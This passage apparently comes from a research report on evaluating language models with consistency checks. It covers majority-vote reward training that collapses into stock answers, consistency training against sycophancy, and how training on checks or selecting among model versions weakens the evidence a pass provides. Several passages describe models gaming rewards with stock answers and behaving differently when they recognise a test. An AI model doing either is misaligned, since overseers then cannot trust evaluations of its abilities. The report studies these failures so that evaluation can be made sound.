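using the pretrained model's probabilities. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. With its sign reversed, it is also roughly the number of bits needed to write the set down in the most efficient code for that model. Coherent answers are therefore ones that the model can describe briefly, because each helps to predict the rest.

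In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations: mustard or some other sauce on burgers, with ketchup or some other sauce on fries. Mustard is then more common than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries, by 35% to 30% in each case. But the likeliest pair is mayonnaise on both, at 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. Considering the answers together changes which ones seem best, but it doesn't make them reliable, because the most coherent pair is still wrong for 70% of people.

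Qiu and colleagues prove that searching for coherent answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the truth. In effect, the pretrained model supplies the information and coherence helps to extract it. The proof gives a lower limit on accuracy in the worst cases and assumes there are some correct answers to learn from. The researchers offer only a conjecture for why coherence alone often works.

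In a small experiment, a Llama model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems based on its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 46%, so accuracy had usually fallen from its peak by the end. Knowing when to stop would have required the correct answers. Early versions sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. The researchers reduced this problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original state.

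### What keeps the training from collapsing

Zhang and colleagues tried to make stock answers harder to learn. In one version of their method, a second model rewords each problem, and a reply earns the reward if it matches the majority answer to the other wording. This turns a paraphrase check into a training signal. In another version, the majority vote comes from a copy of the model that changes much more slowly. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

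| Training | MATH-500 (harder) | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.2% |
| Majority of its own replies | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Majority for the other wording | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Majority of the slowly changing copy | 77.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct answers | 83.6% | 85.1% |

The untrained model did far better on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K, so it probably had trouble putting its GSM8K answers in the expected format. Much of the improvement on GSM8K may come from learning that format. The MATH-500 results are a better guide, and the reworded questions hardly helped there.

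Training with reworded questions stayed stable on a different collection, MATH, but collapsed on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MATH problems allow more varied rewordings. The method also has a simpler weakness. If the model answers 0 to everything, 0 is also the majority answer to the reworded question, so it still earns the full reward. Training with the slowly changing copy stayed stable on both collections. Answering 0 earns the model little reward until the copy starts answering 0 too, which gives the training more time to reward real solutions.

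Shafayat and colleagues found other ways to avoid collapse. When they took the majority votes from the original model and never updated them, training stayed stable and worked about as well. However, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, produced an update much less like the one produced by correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues also prevented collapse by training on the easiest third of DAPO, even after three passes through the problems. They could select these problems without correct answers by choosing those on which the model's replies agreed most.

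Easy problems help partly because of how the reward works. If all the replies to a problem already agree, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others. The incentive to find a shortcut is strongest on problems where the model's replies keep disagreeing.

The model's starting abilities matter too. Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding agreement with the majority answer helped only a mathematics-specialised Qwen model, on both mathematics and science, while general Qwen and Llama models failed. The models that failed on mathematics gave varied replies, but their reasoning supported their final answers less often, both before and during training. The reward began to help a Llama model after the researchers first trained it on a large body of mathematics and on worked solutions. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.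 Specialising in mathematics does not guarantee success, however, because the model that ended up answering 1 to everything was also specialised in mathematics.

| | Training more likely to succeed | Training more likely to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | the model usually finds the right answer | the model often disagrees with itself |
| Wrong answers | differ from problem to problem | share a misconception or stock answer |
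| Reasoning | leads to the final answer | often doesn't support it |
| Source of the majority vote | an older or slowly changing copy | the model in training |
| Length of training | stops near the peak | continues after it |

Research questions tend to fall in the right-hand column, since they are hard and a wrong assumption can affect many answers. A developer can choose the source of the votes, but needs a few correct answers to find the peak. Shafayat and colleagues found a good stopping point by testing the model on 1% of the DAPO problems, and the same point worked well for other exams.

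### Training against pressure

Developers also use consistency to train models to resist a user's opinion. They record a model's answer to a question, add an irrelevant cue such as "I think the answer is B", and train the model to respond as it did without the cue. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried two versions, one that trains the model to produce the same words with the cue as without it and one that trains it to have the same internal activity. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt users' views.

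An earlier experiment shows how far such gains carry over to held-out checks. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist one kind of misleading cue. On tasks outside the training, the model followed that cue 86% less often, and other kinds of cue 37% less often on average. If a model had followed each kind of cue 50 times in 100, these reductions would leave it following the familiar one 7 times and the others about 32 times. An examiner who tested only the familiar cue would greatly overestimate the model's resistance to misleading cues in general.

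Still, 37% is a larger improvement than one might expect from the forecasting results. GPT-4 became no more consistent overall when Fluri and colleagues told it which check to expect, and ArbitrageForecaster did worse on several checks after Paleka and colleagues corrected its forecasts for negation.

This training does not correct the original answer. A model that wrongly says kinetic energy is mv² learns to keep saying so when challenged. The error becomes harder for an examiner to expose, and firmness under questioning becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. Ma and colleagues found that training models not to yield often made them worse at accepting valid corrections, which points to the same danger.

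Training can also teach a model to give whatever answers its grader rewards, as the stock answers show. Models sometimes say during an evaluation that they are probably being tested, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A series of reworded questions is easy to recognise as a test, so a model might take more care to be consistent when answering them than it does in ordinary use.

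### What a pass is worth after training

Training changes the Bayesian calculation at the start of the report. There, 95% of the models with understanding passed a check, as did 20% of those without it, and a pass raised the probability of understanding from 50% to 83%. Suppose that developers now train their models on this kind of check, and that 90% of the models without understanding pass. The probability after a pass is then

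(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

Out of 100 models with understanding and 100 without, 95 and 90 pass, respectively. The examiner therefore learns almost nothing from a pass, although the transcripts may look better than before. A failure is also much weaker evidence than it was. It used to lower the probability of understanding to about 6%, but now 5 models with understanding fail along with 10 without it, so the probability falls only to 33%.

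More checks of the same kind can't make up for this. Even if ten such checks were independent, passing them all would raise the probability to only 63%, less than a single pass did before the training.

Examiners often don't know how a developer trained a model. If an examiner thinks the training was as likely to include the check as not, the expected pass rate for models without understanding is 55%, halfway between 20% and 90%. The probability that a model that passes has understanding is then 63%. A reliable record of which checks the developer used in training could therefore be more useful than another transcript.

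The training might also have given some models real understanding, as the better results with agreement rewards suggest. The examiner should then start with a higher estimate that a model understands. If the training raised the share of models with understanding from 50% to 60%, a pass would raise that estimate only from 60% to about 61%. The rest of the increase from 50% would come from the evidence that the training worked.

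### Checks outside the training

Passing a held-out check can be as strong evidence of understanding as passing a check was before training, if models without understanding still fail the held-out check 80% of the time. The developer has to hold out a whole kind of check, because a new rewording is hardly a new test for a model trained on thousands of rewordings. For example, if a model was trained to keep its kinetic energies consistent when the wording or the speed changes, the developer could hold out checks that compare energy with work. A much higher score on the trained checks than on the held-out ones suggests that the model has learned the checks more than the physics.

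Held-out checks lose their value if developers use them to choose between models. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, none of which understands the subject, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If a developer uses a consistency check to choose which version of a model to release, passing that check is about as weak as evidence of understanding as it would be after direct training on it. An outside examiner can prevent this by keeping the checks secret and using each one for only one decision.

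A second model can also generate new checks designed to make the examinee fail, as the trained rewriter in *Hallucination-R1* did with reworded questions. This makes it harder for the examinee to pass by preparing for a fixed list, and a pass is stronger evidence of understanding if the second model is good at finding errors. However, a failure is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding, because the second model can try so many questions. An examinee that randomly slips on one question in 1,000 has a 95% chance of slipping at least once in 3,000. The examiner should therefore repeat any question that produced a failure and check that the second model didn't change its meaning. If the developer later trains the examinee on these questions, they are no longer held out.

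Examiners can also write their questions after the model has answered an initial question. The developer must stop changing the model at that point, and the examiner should put the new questions to fresh copies of the model without showing them the first answer. Because the new questions depend on that answer, neither the developer nor the model can prepare for those exact questions, though the model may have been trained on similar ones.

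In the sucrose problem, if the model has answered 0 grams, the examiner can ask a fresh copy what fraction of the molecules would be sucrose in a solution of 0 grams of sucrose and 100 grams of water. The stock answer, 0, is correct here, but it contradicts the 3.48% in the original problem. If the model had answered 68.4 grams, the same check would lead back to 3.48%.

A model can still pass the check if its error is consistent. If the model used 300 grams as the weight of a mole of sucrose, it would answer 60 grams, and a fresh copy using the same figure would convert 60 grams back into 3.48%. To find the mistake, the examiner has to ask about something else, such as the weight of a mole calculated from the formula of sucrose, C₁₂H₂₂O₁₁, which is 342 grams.
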